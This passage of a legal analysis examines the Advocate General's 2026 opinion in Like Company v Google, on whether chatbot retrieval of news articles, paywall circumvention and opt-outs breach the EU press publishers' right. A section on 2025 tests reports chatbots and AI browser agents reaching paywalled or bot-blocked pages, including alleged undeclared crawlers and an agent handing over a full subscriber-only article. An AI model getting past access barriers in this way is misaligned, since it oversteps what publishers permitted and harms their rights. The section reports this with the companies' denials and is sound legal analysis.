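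The technical copies are harder to treat as made in Hungary. Nobody directs a copy in a server's memory at the Hungarian public, and *Sportradar* concerned the transmission of data, not the earlier copying. To apply EU law to a copy on an American server, a court would need another reason, such as the copy being an inseparable part of a service aimed at the EU. If a court rejected such a reason, a provider might avoid liability for its technical copies by moving its servers outside the EU, though not for what it shows to European users.

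Szpunar had earlier taken a broad view of the territorial reach of EU copyright law in *Grand Production*, a case on retransmitting television programmes over the internet. The intellectual property blog post *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, on The IPKat, reports his view that the law could apply if people in the EU could access the protected content, even if the original broadcast was directed at a country outside it. The referring court withdrew its questions before the judges could rule. The case also concerned communication to the public, so it offers little help with copies that the public cannot see.

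### The dispute at the hearing

Szpunar's questions at the March 2026 hearing worried some observers because he seemed ready to combine acts that copyright lawyers usually keep separate. On TechnoLlama, Andres Guadamuz describes an exchange about the Rome II Regulation, which sets which law applies to many cross-border claims for damage.

Google's lawyer argued that Hungarian law applied, because Like Company sought protection in Hungary, but that it could not cover training in another country. The lawyer said a court would have to assess each act individually. Szpunar, citing *Acacia*, a case on designs, suggested that a court might instead have to consider the whole chain of actions to determine where the damage occurred. Google replied that copying a book and distributing the copy are separate acts under separate rights, and cited *Austro-Mechana*, a case on copies that people store in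 the cloud. Szpunar did not accept the comparison, because that case concerned private copying.

He offered the analogy of a book that someone copies without authorisation in one country and distributes in another. Guadamuz thought this misleading, since training produces a model, not another copy of the book. He preferred the analogy of a person who reads a copy in one country, then recites or summarises it in another. Guadamuz feared that if courts treated training and answering as one act, they could find infringement in an answer because of what happened during training, even if the answer reproduced nothing protected.

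His analogy assumes that the model contains no copies, which the Munich court rejected for song lyrics. He also argues that an answer based on retrieval, such as the one about the dolphins, may have nothing to do with the training data, so there may be no chain linking the two. This second argument does not depend on whether the model contains copies.

Guadamuz also thought that Szpunar's interchangeable use of "training", "grounding" and "RAG" showed some difficulty with the technical terms. The confusion would matter legally because, on Szpunar's reading of Article 15, treating retrieval as "training" would put it outside the publishers' right.

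In the written opinion, Szpunar distinguishes the terms, and in the part on retrieval he also examines the technical copies separately from the answer. The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), is a little less precise. It describes retrieval as a technology that allows Gemini's language models to gather information from the web, although other software does the searching and fetching.

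### Which technical copies are legally relevant?

Szpunar concludes that retrieval may involve technical reproductions of press publications inside the system, and that these are "legally relevant or freely permitted" depending on the circumstances.

The first conclusion is difficult to dispute, since the reproduction right covers even momentary copies. The retrieved text also has to stay readable by the software, so a provider cannot argue, as developers do about training, that the process only records statistical patterns.

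The Article 15 exclusion for "very short extracts" does not help much at this stage. Bonadio and colleagues argue that retrieval-based summaries fall outside the publishers' right if they paraphrase content within that limit. This may be a good defence of a two-line answer, but the system may have loaded the whole 500-word ferry article to produce it, and that is not a very short extract.

If every such copy needed permission, publishers could use their right over copying to control automated reading. Sganga observes in the chapter *The right of reproduction* that digitisation and the internet have drastically broadened the range of conduct that involves copies, particularly temporary ones. The publishers' right does not protect the facts in an article, which anyone can lawfully read and repeat, but a publisher that could forbid every technical copy could prevent a machine from extracting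 them.

Szpunar avoids this result by making infringement depend on his two factors, unlawful access and recognisable reuse of the article's expression. According to Schrepel, either factor is enough to bring the use within the publisher's right.

If unlawful access is enough on its own for infringement, the infringing copy has to be a technical one, since the answer may contain only facts. A chatbot that got past a paywall to find the ferry's reopening date could infringe even if it gave the user only the date. Where access is lawful and the answer reports only facts, Szpunar's proposal leaves the use free.

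The status of the technical copies is less clear when access is lawful but the answer infringes. The answer might make them unlawful too, or it might be the only infringement. A publisher could win either way, but a claim about the technical copies would matter if a provider found a way to avoid responsibility for the answer.

Neither the press release nor KIberblick identifies the legal basis on which Szpunar considers some technical copies free. Google's two candidate exceptions are the TDM exception and the exception for temporary copies in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive. The summary of the reference by the Court of Justice of the European Union lists "possible free use" of the publisher's content among the subjects of the dispute. A court could also allow certain technical copies without relying on an exception, by interpreting the reproduction right so that it does not cover them.

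Which exception applies matters because a publisher can opt out of the TDM exception but not the one for temporary copies. The judges might not have to decide this, because the Hungarian court asked about an exception only in relation to training.

### Could retrieval be text and data mining?

A provider that relied on the TDM exception for retrieval would have to show that the process analyses text to generate information, as the definition of mining requires.

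Parts of the process fit this definition well. The software analyses the user's question, compares it with thousands of passages and calculates which are relevant. If someone asks how many towns around the lake raised their parking charges this year, the system may have to gather the details from a dozen articles and count the towns. The total is information that none of the articles contained, much like the result of a pharmaceutical company's search for side effects.

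A summary of one named article fits the description of mining less well. The user who asked about Kozsó's dolphins wanted the contents of a particular page, so the system only had to find that page and restate it. The directive's preamble describes mining as a way to process large amounts of information to gain new knowledge and discover new trends. Article 4 sets no minimum amount of text, so a court could accept that a single article is enough to mine, but it would have more trouble finding that a restatement is the product of analysis. The European Copyright Society also rejected the idea that the exception extends to generating text for a user.

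Szpunar's view that Article 4 generally covers training does not settle whether it also covers live retrieval, because a single news article usually matters little to a trained model but may supply nearly everything in an answer produced by retrieval.

A provider meets the lawful access requirement if the page is open, and the opt-out condition if the rightholder has not opted out. It can also easily meet the time limit on keeping copies by deleting them after each answer. A standing index is harder to assess because its operator always expects another question. The operator could argue that mining continues for as long as the index is in use, but then the time limit would hardly restrict anything.

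The three-step test is also harder to satisfy here than for training, because the link between the copy and a lost reader is direct. The system copies an article to answer one person's question, and that person may then not open the article. Even an answer that gives only the ferry's reopening date can have this effect. However, copyright does not protect facts, so a court might count only the readers lost to a close retelling.

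### Could the exception for temporary copies apply?

The temporary copying exception is older than the press publishers' right, but applies to it because Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive extends Articles 5 to 8 of the InfoSoc Directive to press publications, with the necessary adjustments. The extension also covers other exceptions, such as quotation, and the legal protection of technical measures.

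Under Article 5(1), a temporary copy needs no permission if it is transient or incidental and is an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must also be to enable a lawful use or an intermediary's transmission between third parties, and it must have no independent economic significance. A chatbot that turns articles into answers does more than transmit them, so its provider would have to rely on lawful use.

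In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the Court of Justice applied these conditions to a news service that printed eleven-word extracts. It held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the process deletes it automatically once it has served its purpose. The printed extracts failed this test because they would last until someone threw them away.

The Court treated caches more generously in *Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2014), usually called *Meltwater*. Meltwater monitored news websites for its customers and sent them reports with links and short extracts. British newspapers argued that the customers needed a licence to view these reports online, because viewing them copied the text onto the screen and into the browser's cache. The Court held that both kinds of copy could be lawful. A cached copy could stay on the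 computer after the customer closed the page, but it was incidental because it had no existence or purpose independent of browsing.

A retrieval system's context window resembles the on-screen copy in *Meltwater*. It holds the text while the model generates an answer, and an automated process can delete the text afterwards. The user may keep the conversation open for an hour, but the Court accepted in *Meltwater* that a person may decide when the process ends, provided that deletion then follows automatically. Passages that stay in a log until engineers delete them look more like the paper printout in *Infopaq*.

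The search index is also unlikely to qualify. It exists before anyone asks a question and serves millions of later searches. Keeping copies is a main function of the index, even if an operator could call them incidental to searching. A browser's cache, by contrast, only makes browsing quicker.

Whether retrieval copies are **an integral and essential part of the process** is fairly easy to decide. In its second *Infopaq* ruling, in 2012, the Court accepted that copies meeting this condition could be made at the beginning or end of a process, and that a person could start the process by hand. A chatbot cannot answer from an article without loading the text, so the working copy should qualify. Caches have some support from *Meltwater*, because the Court thought that the internet could not handle current traffic efficiently without them. A provider would have to show that its own cache is similarly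 necessary, rather than just a way to save money on fetching pages.

The condition of lawful use links the hidden copies to the visible answer more directly than the other conditions do. In the 2012 ruling, the Court considered that Infopaq's copying could enable it to draft summaries of newspaper articles efficiently. The newspapers had not authorised the summaries, but the use was lawful because neither EU nor Danish law restricted drafting them. A chatbot's summaries are a close parallel, although Infopaq employed people to write its own.

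Publishers can fairly reply that the EU legislature created the press publishers' right in 2019, partly in response to services such as media monitoring, so an activity that was unrestricted in 2012 may now fall within Article 15. But the right does not extend to facts, so a purely factual summary should still be a lawful use. A summary that reproduces too much of an article's expression would not be, and the provider could lose the exception for the copies made to produce it.

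This makes the legality of a technical copy depend on what the model later writes, so a provider cannot know whether it may load an article until it sees the answer. That seems awkward, but a provider can manage it by designing its system to report facts briefly and checking the answers. This would work less well for a general service that summarises, translates or rewrites a page at the user's request.

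The word "sole" creates another risk. If the provider also keeps the retrieved text to train its next model, the copy has a purpose beyond answering the user. The provider would need to rely on Article 4 for the training and comply with its rules on opt-outs.

Finally, a copy has independent economic significance if it earns a profit beyond that from the lawful use, or if the process modifies the work. The text in a context window seems to have no separate value, because customers pay for the answer, but a cache that the provider licenses to other companies does have separate value. The rule on modification could cause more trouble, since the software cuts the article into passages and the model turns them into a new text. Providers can reply that the passages remain unchanged, and that the new text is the answer, which a court should assess separately.

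*Meltwater* is weaker authority for chatbot companies than it may appear. The ruling protected people who viewed web pages, whereas Meltwater had accepted that it needed a licence for its service. A chatbot user is in roughly the position of Meltwater's customers, while Google is closer to Meltwater. In addition, the British court had already found that the customers' viewing was lawful and that their copies had no independent economic significance, so the Court of Justice dealt mainly with how the copies worked and how long they lasted.

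### The ferry article

In the ferry example, Article 5(1) probably covers the copy in the context window, because the provider needed the text to generate an answer, deleted it automatically and used it to report a date. The provider did not bypass any technical measure, and the answer does not reuse the article's expression. Under Szpunar's proposed test, the publisher would have no claim over that answer.

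Rijo reports that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that a publisher gives an implied licence for the use by leaving a page open. The provider therefore needs an exception, or an interpretation of the reproduction right that excludes the copy.

The copy of the page stored in the search index needs a different justification. Article 4 is the better candidate, because the page was open to everyone and the publisher had not opted out. The Budapest Court of Appeal has already treated indexing as text and data mining. If the Court of Justice took a narrower view, the provider might still argue that the publisher had consented to ordinary search, but it would then have to show that the consent also covered a chatbot's use of the stored text.

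Now suppose the reader then asks for the whole story, and the chatbot retells the article paragraph by paragraph, including the long account of the ferry company's finances. The system may already have the text in its context window, so it need not fetch or copy anything else from the site. Even so, the provider would have a much weaker claim that it holds the text only for a lawful use.

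## Why can getting past a paywall breach the publisher's right?

If a newspaper prints the date a ferry reopens only in an article for subscribers, Szpunar's proposal would let the newspaper sue a chatbot company whose system got past the paywall to find the date. The newspaper could sue even though nobody owns the date, and even if the user saw nothing else from the article.

### Is unlawful access enough on its own?

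*Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, joins Szpunar's two factors, unlawful access and recognisable reuse, with "and". A reader could therefore think a publisher must prove both.

Szpunar can hardly mean that both are necessary, because a chatbot could then retell an open article almost word for word without infringing, having reached the page lawfully. The dolphin article was free to read, so if lawful access were a complete defence, he would not have needed to consider whether Gemini's answer infringed. He did consider it and found, as Rijo reports, that the answer does not appear to meet the test.

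The commentators Schrepel and Rijo also read the opinion as treating the factors as alternatives, and KIberblick lists two separate cases in which a relevant reproduction takes place. The opinion's layout supports this reading, because Szpunar examines the technical copies under one heading and asks under the next whether the answer is "in itself" a reproduction. Unlawful access is therefore very probably enough to breach the publisher's right, even when the answer repeats only facts.

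The press release describes access as unlawful "in particular" where the chatbot circumvents a technical measure, which suggests that circumvention is the main example but perhaps not the only one. Schrepel's paraphrase of the proposed ruling mentions only circumvention. The difference does not matter for an ordinary paywall, but it could change the outcome of a case about a pirated copy.

### From a free fact to an infringing copy

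The argument has five steps, and only some of them are demonstrably Szpunar's.

1. Facts are free. Szpunar holds that the publishers' right gives publishers no monopoly on the news.
2. To find a fact in an article, the system usually has to copy the article. Szpunar accepts that retrieval may involve such technical copies.
3. The law permits these copies only in some circumstances. This is also his view, and the exceptions for text and data mining and for temporary copies both contain conditions.
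4. Unlawful access means that the conditions are not met. Szpunar makes unlawful access a factor, but the explanation through the exceptions is a reconstruction.
5. A copy that no exception covers infringes the reproduction right, whatever the chatbot later tells the user. This follows if the two factors are alternatives.

The fourth step is easy to defend for the mining exception, because Article 4 covers only "lawfully accessible" material. The temporary copying exception instead requires a lawful use. Under the preamble to the InfoSoc Directive, a use is lawful if the rightholder has authorised it or the law does not restrict it. EU law restricts circumventing technical measures, so a provider would struggle to argue that a copy obtained that way was part of a lawful use.

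*Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), usually called *Filmspeler*, gives this reasoning some support. The case concerned a media player with software that led buyers to unlicensed film streams. The Court of Justice held that the temporary copies made while people watched those streams did not qualify for the exception. It took into account that buyers knowingly used an unauthorised free offer, and that such viewing would normally reduce lawful sales. In *Filmspeler* the source itself was unlawful, whereas a paywalled article is on the publisher's own site and only the means of access is unlawful. The economic argument still applies well, since a subscription newspaper sells access to its articles.

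Szpunar also defends the result on economic grounds. The market premises that Schrepel collected from the opinion include one at point 234, that chatbots which circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. The threat is clear, but the claim about value is more doubtful, because an accurate fact from behind a paywall can be very useful to someone who will never subscribe. Still, that usefulness does not show that the chatbot company should get the article for free.

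A more serious objection is that neither directive gives publishers a right to control access to information as such. If it is always an infringement for a machine to pass a barrier, a publisher can put unprotected facts behind one and gain something close to that right. Copyright scholars have made this complaint about technical protection measures since the 1990s.

The fact stays free for anyone who learns it lawfully. A subscriber may repeat the ferry date, a rival newspaper may report it, and the chatbot may take it from the rival's open page. A man who steals a newspaper from a kiosk may tell everyone the football results, but he is still liable for the theft. This argument is weakest for an exclusive investigation, which may not appear on any other page for a day or two. Even then, a chatbot company can buy access or wait, as other newspapers do.

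Andres Guadamuz complained on TechnoLlama that, at the hearing, Szpunar seemed ready to let an unlawful input make an otherwise lawful output unlawful. The proposal on paywalls need not have that effect, because a factual answer can be lawful even if fetching the page infringed the publisher's right. In that case, a court could order the provider to stop fetching the pages and award what a licence would have cost, but it would have less reason to treat each user who read the answer as a separate loss.

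### What makes a technical measure "effective"?

EU copyright law defines "effective" in Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive. The press release uses the word without citing that article, so applying the definition to Szpunar's test is an inference, though a natural one.

Article 6(3) defines a technological measure as any technology, device or component designed, in normal operation, to prevent or restrict acts the rightholder has not authorised. The measure counts as effective where the rightholder controls the use of the material through an access control, a protection process such as encryption, or a copy control mechanism "which achieves the protection objective".

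Taken literally, those last words would make the provision useless, since a measure that someone has circumvented did not achieve its objective on that occasion. A Helsinki district court came close to this reading in 2007, when it acquitted two defendants who had helped others bypass the encryption on DVDs. The court no longer considered the encryption effective because tools for bypassing it had become so common. The appeal court reversed the ruling in 2008. The better view is that a measure is effective if it works against ordinary users in ordinary conditions.

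Szpunar took a similar approach to geo-blocking, which restricts a service to certain countries, in his 2022 opinion in *Grand Production*. He did not hold a streaming service responsible merely because some viewers used a VPN to get around its geo-blocking, unless the service had deliberately used ineffective blocking. By the same reasoning, a newspaper does not lose its protection merely because some visitors can get past its paywall, but it might if it deliberately used an ineffective one.

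Some paywalls send the text only to recognised subscribers, and these easily meet the definition. Others send the whole article to every visitor and rely on the browser to hide most of it. These still control what most people can read, but a provider could argue that the publisher gave the text to everyone who requested the page. The definition does not clearly settle whether that argument is right.

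A measure must also be proportionate. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), a case about game consoles, the Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether other measures would give comparable protection while interfering less with lawful activities. A publisher that blocked all automated visitors, including software that reads pages aloud to blind people, might have to explain why a narrower block would not have protected it comparably.

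### The separate ban on circumvention

Article 6 also prohibits circumvention itself. Member states must provide legal protection against anyone who circumvents an effective technological measure and knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. The protection must also cover trade in tools and services for circumvention.

This ban originally protected authors, performers, film producers and other existing rightholders. Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive extends it to press publications. The definition in Article 6(3) already mentions "any right related to copyright", so the ban might have covered the press publishers' right without Article 15(3), but that provision removes the doubt.

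Under the ban on circumvention, a publisher must show what the person responsible knew or should have known, but not which copies the system made. The reproduction right does not require proof of knowledge. A publisher with a paywall could rely on both the ban and the publishers' right. The Hungarian court asked only about the publishers' right, so Szpunar's proposal treats circumvention as a reason for finding that right infringed.

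The mining exception does not entitle a company to bypass a technical barrier either. Where such a barrier prevents someone from using the exception, the CDSM Directive applies Article 6(4) of the InfoSoc Directive. It requires member states to ensure that rightholders provide the means of using certain exceptions, but only to people who already have legal access. A company might therefore ask the publisher for a workable way to mine its archive, but only if it already has a subscription.

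Google has separately accepted a similar rule for training by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise that their crawlers will not circumvent effective technological measures, as Article 6(3) defines them, when gathering training data. The code specifically mentions subscription models and paywalls, which is good evidence that an ordinary paywall can be an effective measure. But the commitment concerns mining and training, so a company could keep it and still dispute what the law requires of live retrieval.

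### What the cases on links add

Case law on hyperlinks helps to explain why a barrier can make a use unlawful when it would otherwise need no permission. In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists objected to a website that linked to their newspaper articles. The Court of Justice held that the links were lawful because the articles were open to every internet user. It added that a link would need permission if it let people get around a restriction that reserved an article for subscribers. Those people would be a new public, which the rightholder had not taken into account when it published the article.

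*VG Bild-Kunst v Stiftung Preußischer Kulturbesitz* (C-392/19, 2021) extended this to material that everyone could see. The Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation runs the German Digital Library, whose website displays small versions of pictures held by museums and archives. VG Bild-Kunst, a collecting society for visual artists, would license the pictures only if the foundation used technical measures against framing, which displays part of one website inside another. The foundation refused and went to court.

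The Grand Chamber sided with the collecting society on the main point, holding that someone who frames a picture despite the rightholder's measures against framing communicates it to a new public and needs permission. The Court also held that a rightholder may limit framing only through effective technological measures within the meaning of Article 6, because an individual user would otherwise find it hard to tell whether the rightholder objected.

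Szpunar was also the Advocate General in that case, but the Court did not follow him and gave the technical barrier more weight than he had proposed. He had distinguished between pictures that appear automatically, which he thought needed permission, and framed links that a user clicks. He thought a measure against framing made no difference for clickable links, because it restricted only how people viewed a picture that was already open to all.

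The judgment supports treating a block on scraping as legally relevant even where people can read the page freely, since the pictures in Berlin were also open to human visitors. It is less useful for the technical copies, because it concerned communication to the public, and framing need not involve copying. The headings of the opinion show that Szpunar applies the related tests of "specific technical means" and a "new public" to the chatbot's answer. The press release mentions neither *VG Bild-Kunst* nor *Svensson*, so using them to explain unlawful access is also a reconstruction.

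The Court's requirement that measures be effective may also be stricter than some national law. In its 2010 *Session-ID* ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a map company that had used a simple technical device to make visitors enter through its home page. The device did not have to be effective in the sense of the circumvention ban, as long as it made the company's wishes recognisable. A publisher with a weak bot block would prefer that approach, but *VG Bild-Kunst* makes it hard to defend, at least for communication to the public.

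### How the rule applies to different pages

A subscriber-only page is the simplest case, since the press release uses a paywall as its example. Under Szpunar's proposal, if a chatbot gets past an effective paywall without permission, the resulting copy is relevant to the publisher's reproduction right. The result changes if the provider has bought a licence that covers the use.

The conclusion may also change if a subscriber pastes the article into the conversation. According to a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Google told the Hungarian court that the chatbot can display a modified version of an article when the user has supplied the original. The subscriber might be breaking the subscription terms, and the chatbot's answer might still reuse too much of the article. But it would be odd to say that the chatbot circumvented the paywall, because the provider's system has not visited the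 publisher's site.

With a metered paywall, anyone can read a few articles each month before the publisher asks for payment. A fetch within the free allowance looks like lawful access. A system that evades the count to keep reading does not, because the count restricts access. An intermediate case is a provider that fetches an article once, within its allowance, and uses the stored text to answer thousands of people. The provider has not evaded the meter, so the publisher's better argument concerns the stored copy, which has to satisfy an exception of its own.

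A free login that requires only an email address can still be an effective measure, because Article 6(3) depends on control, not on price, and a page behind a login is not open to every internet user. The case is harder when a bot signs in with a valid account under terms that forbid automated use, because it passes the barrier in the intended way but breaches the terms. The press release does not address whether a breach of contract makes access unlawful. *VG Bild-Kunst* suggests caution, since the Court would not let a rightholder limit its consent by words alone. However, the rightholder in that case had published to the whole internet, while this publisher has put its page behind a login.

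Szpunar's proposal also covers sites that block bots but let people read everything, because the measures it protects include those designed to restrict scraping. This is important for advertising-funded publishers such as Like Company, which want people to read their sites freely. The measure must still be effective. A server that refuses to deliver pages to a bot is much more likely to qualify than a robots.txt file, which is only a request that bots stay away and whose legal force is a separate matter.

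A paywalled article is harder to classify when the publisher opens it to search crawlers. Google's guidance lets a publisher show the full text to Google's crawler but only the beginning to readers, so that people can find the article through search. Google Search may therefore hold the whole text with the publisher's permission, and a chatbot that draws on the Search database would not have to get past the paywall.

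Szpunar's rejection of implied consent for open pages suggests that permission to index an article should not count as permission for a chatbot to use it. A publisher that lets a crawler in for search has, if anything, consented to less than one that leaves the page open to everyone. His opinion on the Belgian law also supports this. According to the CJEU, he thinks publishers must remain free to refuse a use or allow it without payment, so a publisher can consistently let a search engine use an article for free while refusing the chatbot.

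But using a text without consent is not the same as accessing it unlawfully, and Google's crawler had been invited in. To apply the rule on unlawful access, a court would have to hold that access given for one purpose becomes unlawful when a company uses the text for another. The Advocate General does not say this in the reported parts of the opinion. If the court refused, the publisher would have to argue that no exception covers the copy in the index, or that the answer reuses the article's expression.

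The last example is a pirated copy on another site. If someone else has already copied the article from behind the paywall and posted it openly, the chatbot circumvents nothing by retrieving it. KIberblick reports that, for training, Szpunar excludes obviously illegal sources from lawful access. It reports no such statement about retrieval, so he may not have made one. However, the phrase "in particular" leaves room for applying the same exclusion to retrieval, and *Filmspeler* supports doing so for sites that plainly offer unlicensed material.

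A copy on an ordinary blog is harder to classify. Because of the exclusion for individual users, a hobby blogger who reposts an article may not infringe the publishers' right, even if the repost infringes the journalist's copyright. A court would then have to decide whether infringing the journalist's copyright makes the blog an unlawful source for the purposes of the publishers' right. It would also have to decide how much a provider should check in the seconds before its chatbot answers. In *GS Media* (2016), another case on links, the Court presumed that people who post links for profit know when the linked material is unlawful, but allowed them to rebut the presumption. A similar presumption might work for chatbot providers, although their retrieval systems select pages automatically, without a person choosing each one.

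### What crawlers reached in 2025

Tests that researchers and companies published in 2025 show that AI products sometimes obtained material from restricted pages. The tests are less informative about how often this happened. The best-documented cases concern OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company.

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight chatbots that can search the web. They took ten articles from each of twenty publishers, gave each chatbot an excerpt from every article and asked it to identify the source. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the ninety excerpts from articles that its crawler should not have been able to reach. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine had instructed Perplexity's crawlers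 not to access its site.

The researchers acknowledged that a chatbot could have found the answers elsewhere, such as on an open page about the article. They had also chosen excerpts that could be traced to the original with an ordinary Google search. The test is therefore a reason to suspect that Perplexity fetched the full articles, but it does not show that it did. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied. OpenAI said that it helps users discover publishers' work, and Microsoft said that it respects robots.txt.

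In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported a better-controlled test. It had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and had forbidden bots to visit them. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers when a site blocked its declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped when the site refused it access.

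Perplexity rejected the report, which a spokesperson called a sales pitch. The company said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from an outside browser service for Perplexity's. It also argued that software that fetches a page in response to a user's question acts for that user and should not be treated as a crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But its test avoids the main weakness of the Tow Center's, because text from an unindexed site is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. The test sites were not news sites and had no paywall, so the results are evidence only about bot blocks.

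In October 2025, Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska asked two web browsers with built-in AI agents, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. Both supplied it. The companies' standard chatbots declined and said that the magazine had blocked their crawlers. A browser agent looks to a website much like the person using it, so a block aimed at crawlers may not stop it. If that person has a subscription, the access is not obviously unlawful.

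The following month, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archives contained full articles from newspapers and magazines with paywalls. Common Crawl, a non-profit, replied that its crawler collects publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and uses no methods designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true if a publisher's server sent the full text and relied on the reader's browser to hide it. The dispute is about training data, but if a chatbot retrieved such a page live, a court would face the same question of whether the paywall was effective.

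### How could a publisher prove it?

A publisher can seldom tell how a chatbot obtained an article. The publisher's server records show which pages a visitor requested, but a bot that does not identify itself may look like a reader. Even if the chatbot's answer mentions a detail from a paywalled report, the system may not have got past the paywall. It may have used another newspaper's summary, a licensed copy or text that a user pasted in.

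A publisher can improve the evidence by placing a distinctive passage on a restricted page and checking whether a chatbot repeats it. Reddit used this technique before it sued Perplexity and several data-scraping companies in New York in October 2025. According to its complaint, it created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and Perplexity's answers contained the post within hours. Perplexity said it would fight for users' access to public knowledge. A planted passage can show where the text came from, but it may not show which company obtained it. A newspaper would also have to take care not to mislead its subscribers.

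EU procedural law can help a publisher that already has some evidence to get more. Under the 2004 Enforcement Directive, which covers intellectual property rights generally, a court can order the other side to produce specified evidence that it controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. The publisher would probably ask for the provider's retrieval logs. It must first present reasonably available evidence that supports its claim, which is easier for a large newspaper with technical staff than for a local portal. The provider may also have deleted the logs, and deleting working copies quickly is otherwise good practice.

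KIberblick reports that, for training, Szpunar points to the summaries that the AI Act requires as a way for rightholders to check whether developers respect their objections. Those summaries do not cover the pages a chatbot fetches after training. His presumption that Gemini used Like Company's articles in its answers does not help a publisher prove that a bot got past a barrier either, because those pages were open and the case did not require such proof.

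A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would reverse the burden of proof. If there were signs making it plausible that an AI provider had used protected content, the bill would presume that it had, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The presumption would not necessarily establish that the provider got the content by unlawful means.

Existing law might produce a similar effect, depending on why unlawful access matters. In civil litigation, claimants normally have to prove the infringement, and defendants have to prove the facts that bring them within an exception. If unlawful access is part of the infringement, the publisher has to show how the bot gained access to the article. If lawful access is a condition of the exception Google relies on, the publisher only has to show that Google copied the article, and Google has to show that it accessed the text lawfully.

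## What must a publisher do to refuse?

A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI systems can state its refusal in its website's terms, publish instructions for crawlers, or set its server to block bots. A developer may copy an open article for training unless the rightholder has objected, but a chatbot provider cannot treat the lack of an objection as permission for live retrieval. Szpunar would allow purely factual answers even if the publisher objected, so a publisher that wants to prevent them has to do more than object.

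The table sets out the position under the Advocate General's opinion. Some of his views on training are provisional. "Probably" marks inferences that he is not reported to have drawn.

| What the publisher does | Training | Live retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page open | The TDM exception applies as a rule | No implied consent, but purely factual answers are free |
| States a reservation in its terms | The exception does not apply if current crawlers reliably understand the terms | Probably does not prevent purely factual answers |
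| Publishes instructions in robots.txt | The exception does not apply | Probably removes the TDM exception, but probably creates no technical barrier |
| Blocks bots technically | Developers may not circumvent the block | A chatbot that circumvents an effective block can infringe the publisher's right |

### What counts as a reservation?

Under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, the TDM exception does not apply if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use of their material "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content on the public web. A publisher must state its refusal but does not have to give reasons or contact developers individually.

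The words "such as" suggest that machine-readable means are only one option. Under the stricter wording of recital 18, part of the directive's preamble, they are the only appropriate way to reserve rights in content on the public web. These means include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. A recital helps courts interpret a directive but cannot override its articles. Germany wrote the stricter version into its copyright act.

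The mention of terms and conditions is confusing because lawyers write them in ordinary sentences for people to read. If they count as machine-readable merely because software can load the text, the requirement excludes almost nothing on the web. If software must also be able to interpret the refusal, whether a reservation is valid depends on how good the software is.

KIberblick reports that Szpunar takes the second approach. He names robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, as a common way to opt out, and also accepts Google's own setting, Google-Extended. A reservation in a site's terms can be enough if current crawlers reliably recognise it. He considers uniform standards ideal and expects them to emerge.

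Only a rightholder can make a reservation. In Szpunar's view, the press publishers' right does not cover training, so a publisher that holds no other right cannot make a reservation against training. The publisher's instructions may still work in practice, because several AI companies have promised to follow robots.txt without checking who holds the rights.

Recital 18 also limits the effect of a reservation. Other uses should remain unaffected, including those that the exception for temporary copies permits.

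### A refusal in ordinary language

The Hamburg courts considered a written reservation in *Kneschke v LAION*. The dispute was over a photograph by Robert Kneschke that the non-profit LAION downloaded in 2021 for its dataset of nearly six billion image links. Kneschke offered his pictures through the stock agency Bigstock, whose terms prohibited using automated programs to scrape the site.

The regional court decided the case under the research exception on 27 September 2024, so it did not have to rule on the terms. But it thought that a reservation in ordinary language could well be machine-readable, depending on the technology available when the copying took place. It saw a contradiction in letting developers build models that understand language while also letting them ignore a refusal because it was written in ordinary language.

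The appeal court was less favourable to the photographer. On 10 December 2025, it held that the reservation was not machine-readable, because Kneschke had not shown that 2021 technology could interpret it automatically. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

For both courts, the answer depended on when the copying took place, so the same sentence in a website's terms could have been ineffective in 2021 and valid today, because current language models can easily interpret a plain refusal. But a crawler is usually a much simpler program, and it may never load the page that contains the terms. If Szpunar's condition refers to what crawlers themselves can interpret, it could be stricter than the regional court's reasoning. A publisher that relies on its terms alone takes a risk it could avoid by adding a few lines to robots.txt.

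A website's terms can also form a contract, separately from any reservation under Article 4(3). In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive did not prevent an airline from restricting by contract the use of a database protected by neither copyright nor the special database right. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box to accept its terms. A newspaper would find it harder to show that a chatbot company had agreed to terms behind a link at the bottom of the page. Whether the company had agreed would depend on national contract law.

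### Instructions to named bots

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should not visit. Rules marked with an asterisk apply to every crawler that the file does not name. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a formal specification in 2022.

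Which bots a publisher names when it opts out can decide a case, as the Amsterdam District Court's ruling of 30 October 2024 in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* shows. HowardsHome monitored news sites for its customers and sent them links to articles with short pieces of text. When DPG Media and other publishers sued, HowardsHome relied on the Dutch version of the TDM exception, arguing that the publishers had excluded only particular AI bots, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. The court agreed and found that the publishers had not adequately reserved their rights against HowardsHome.

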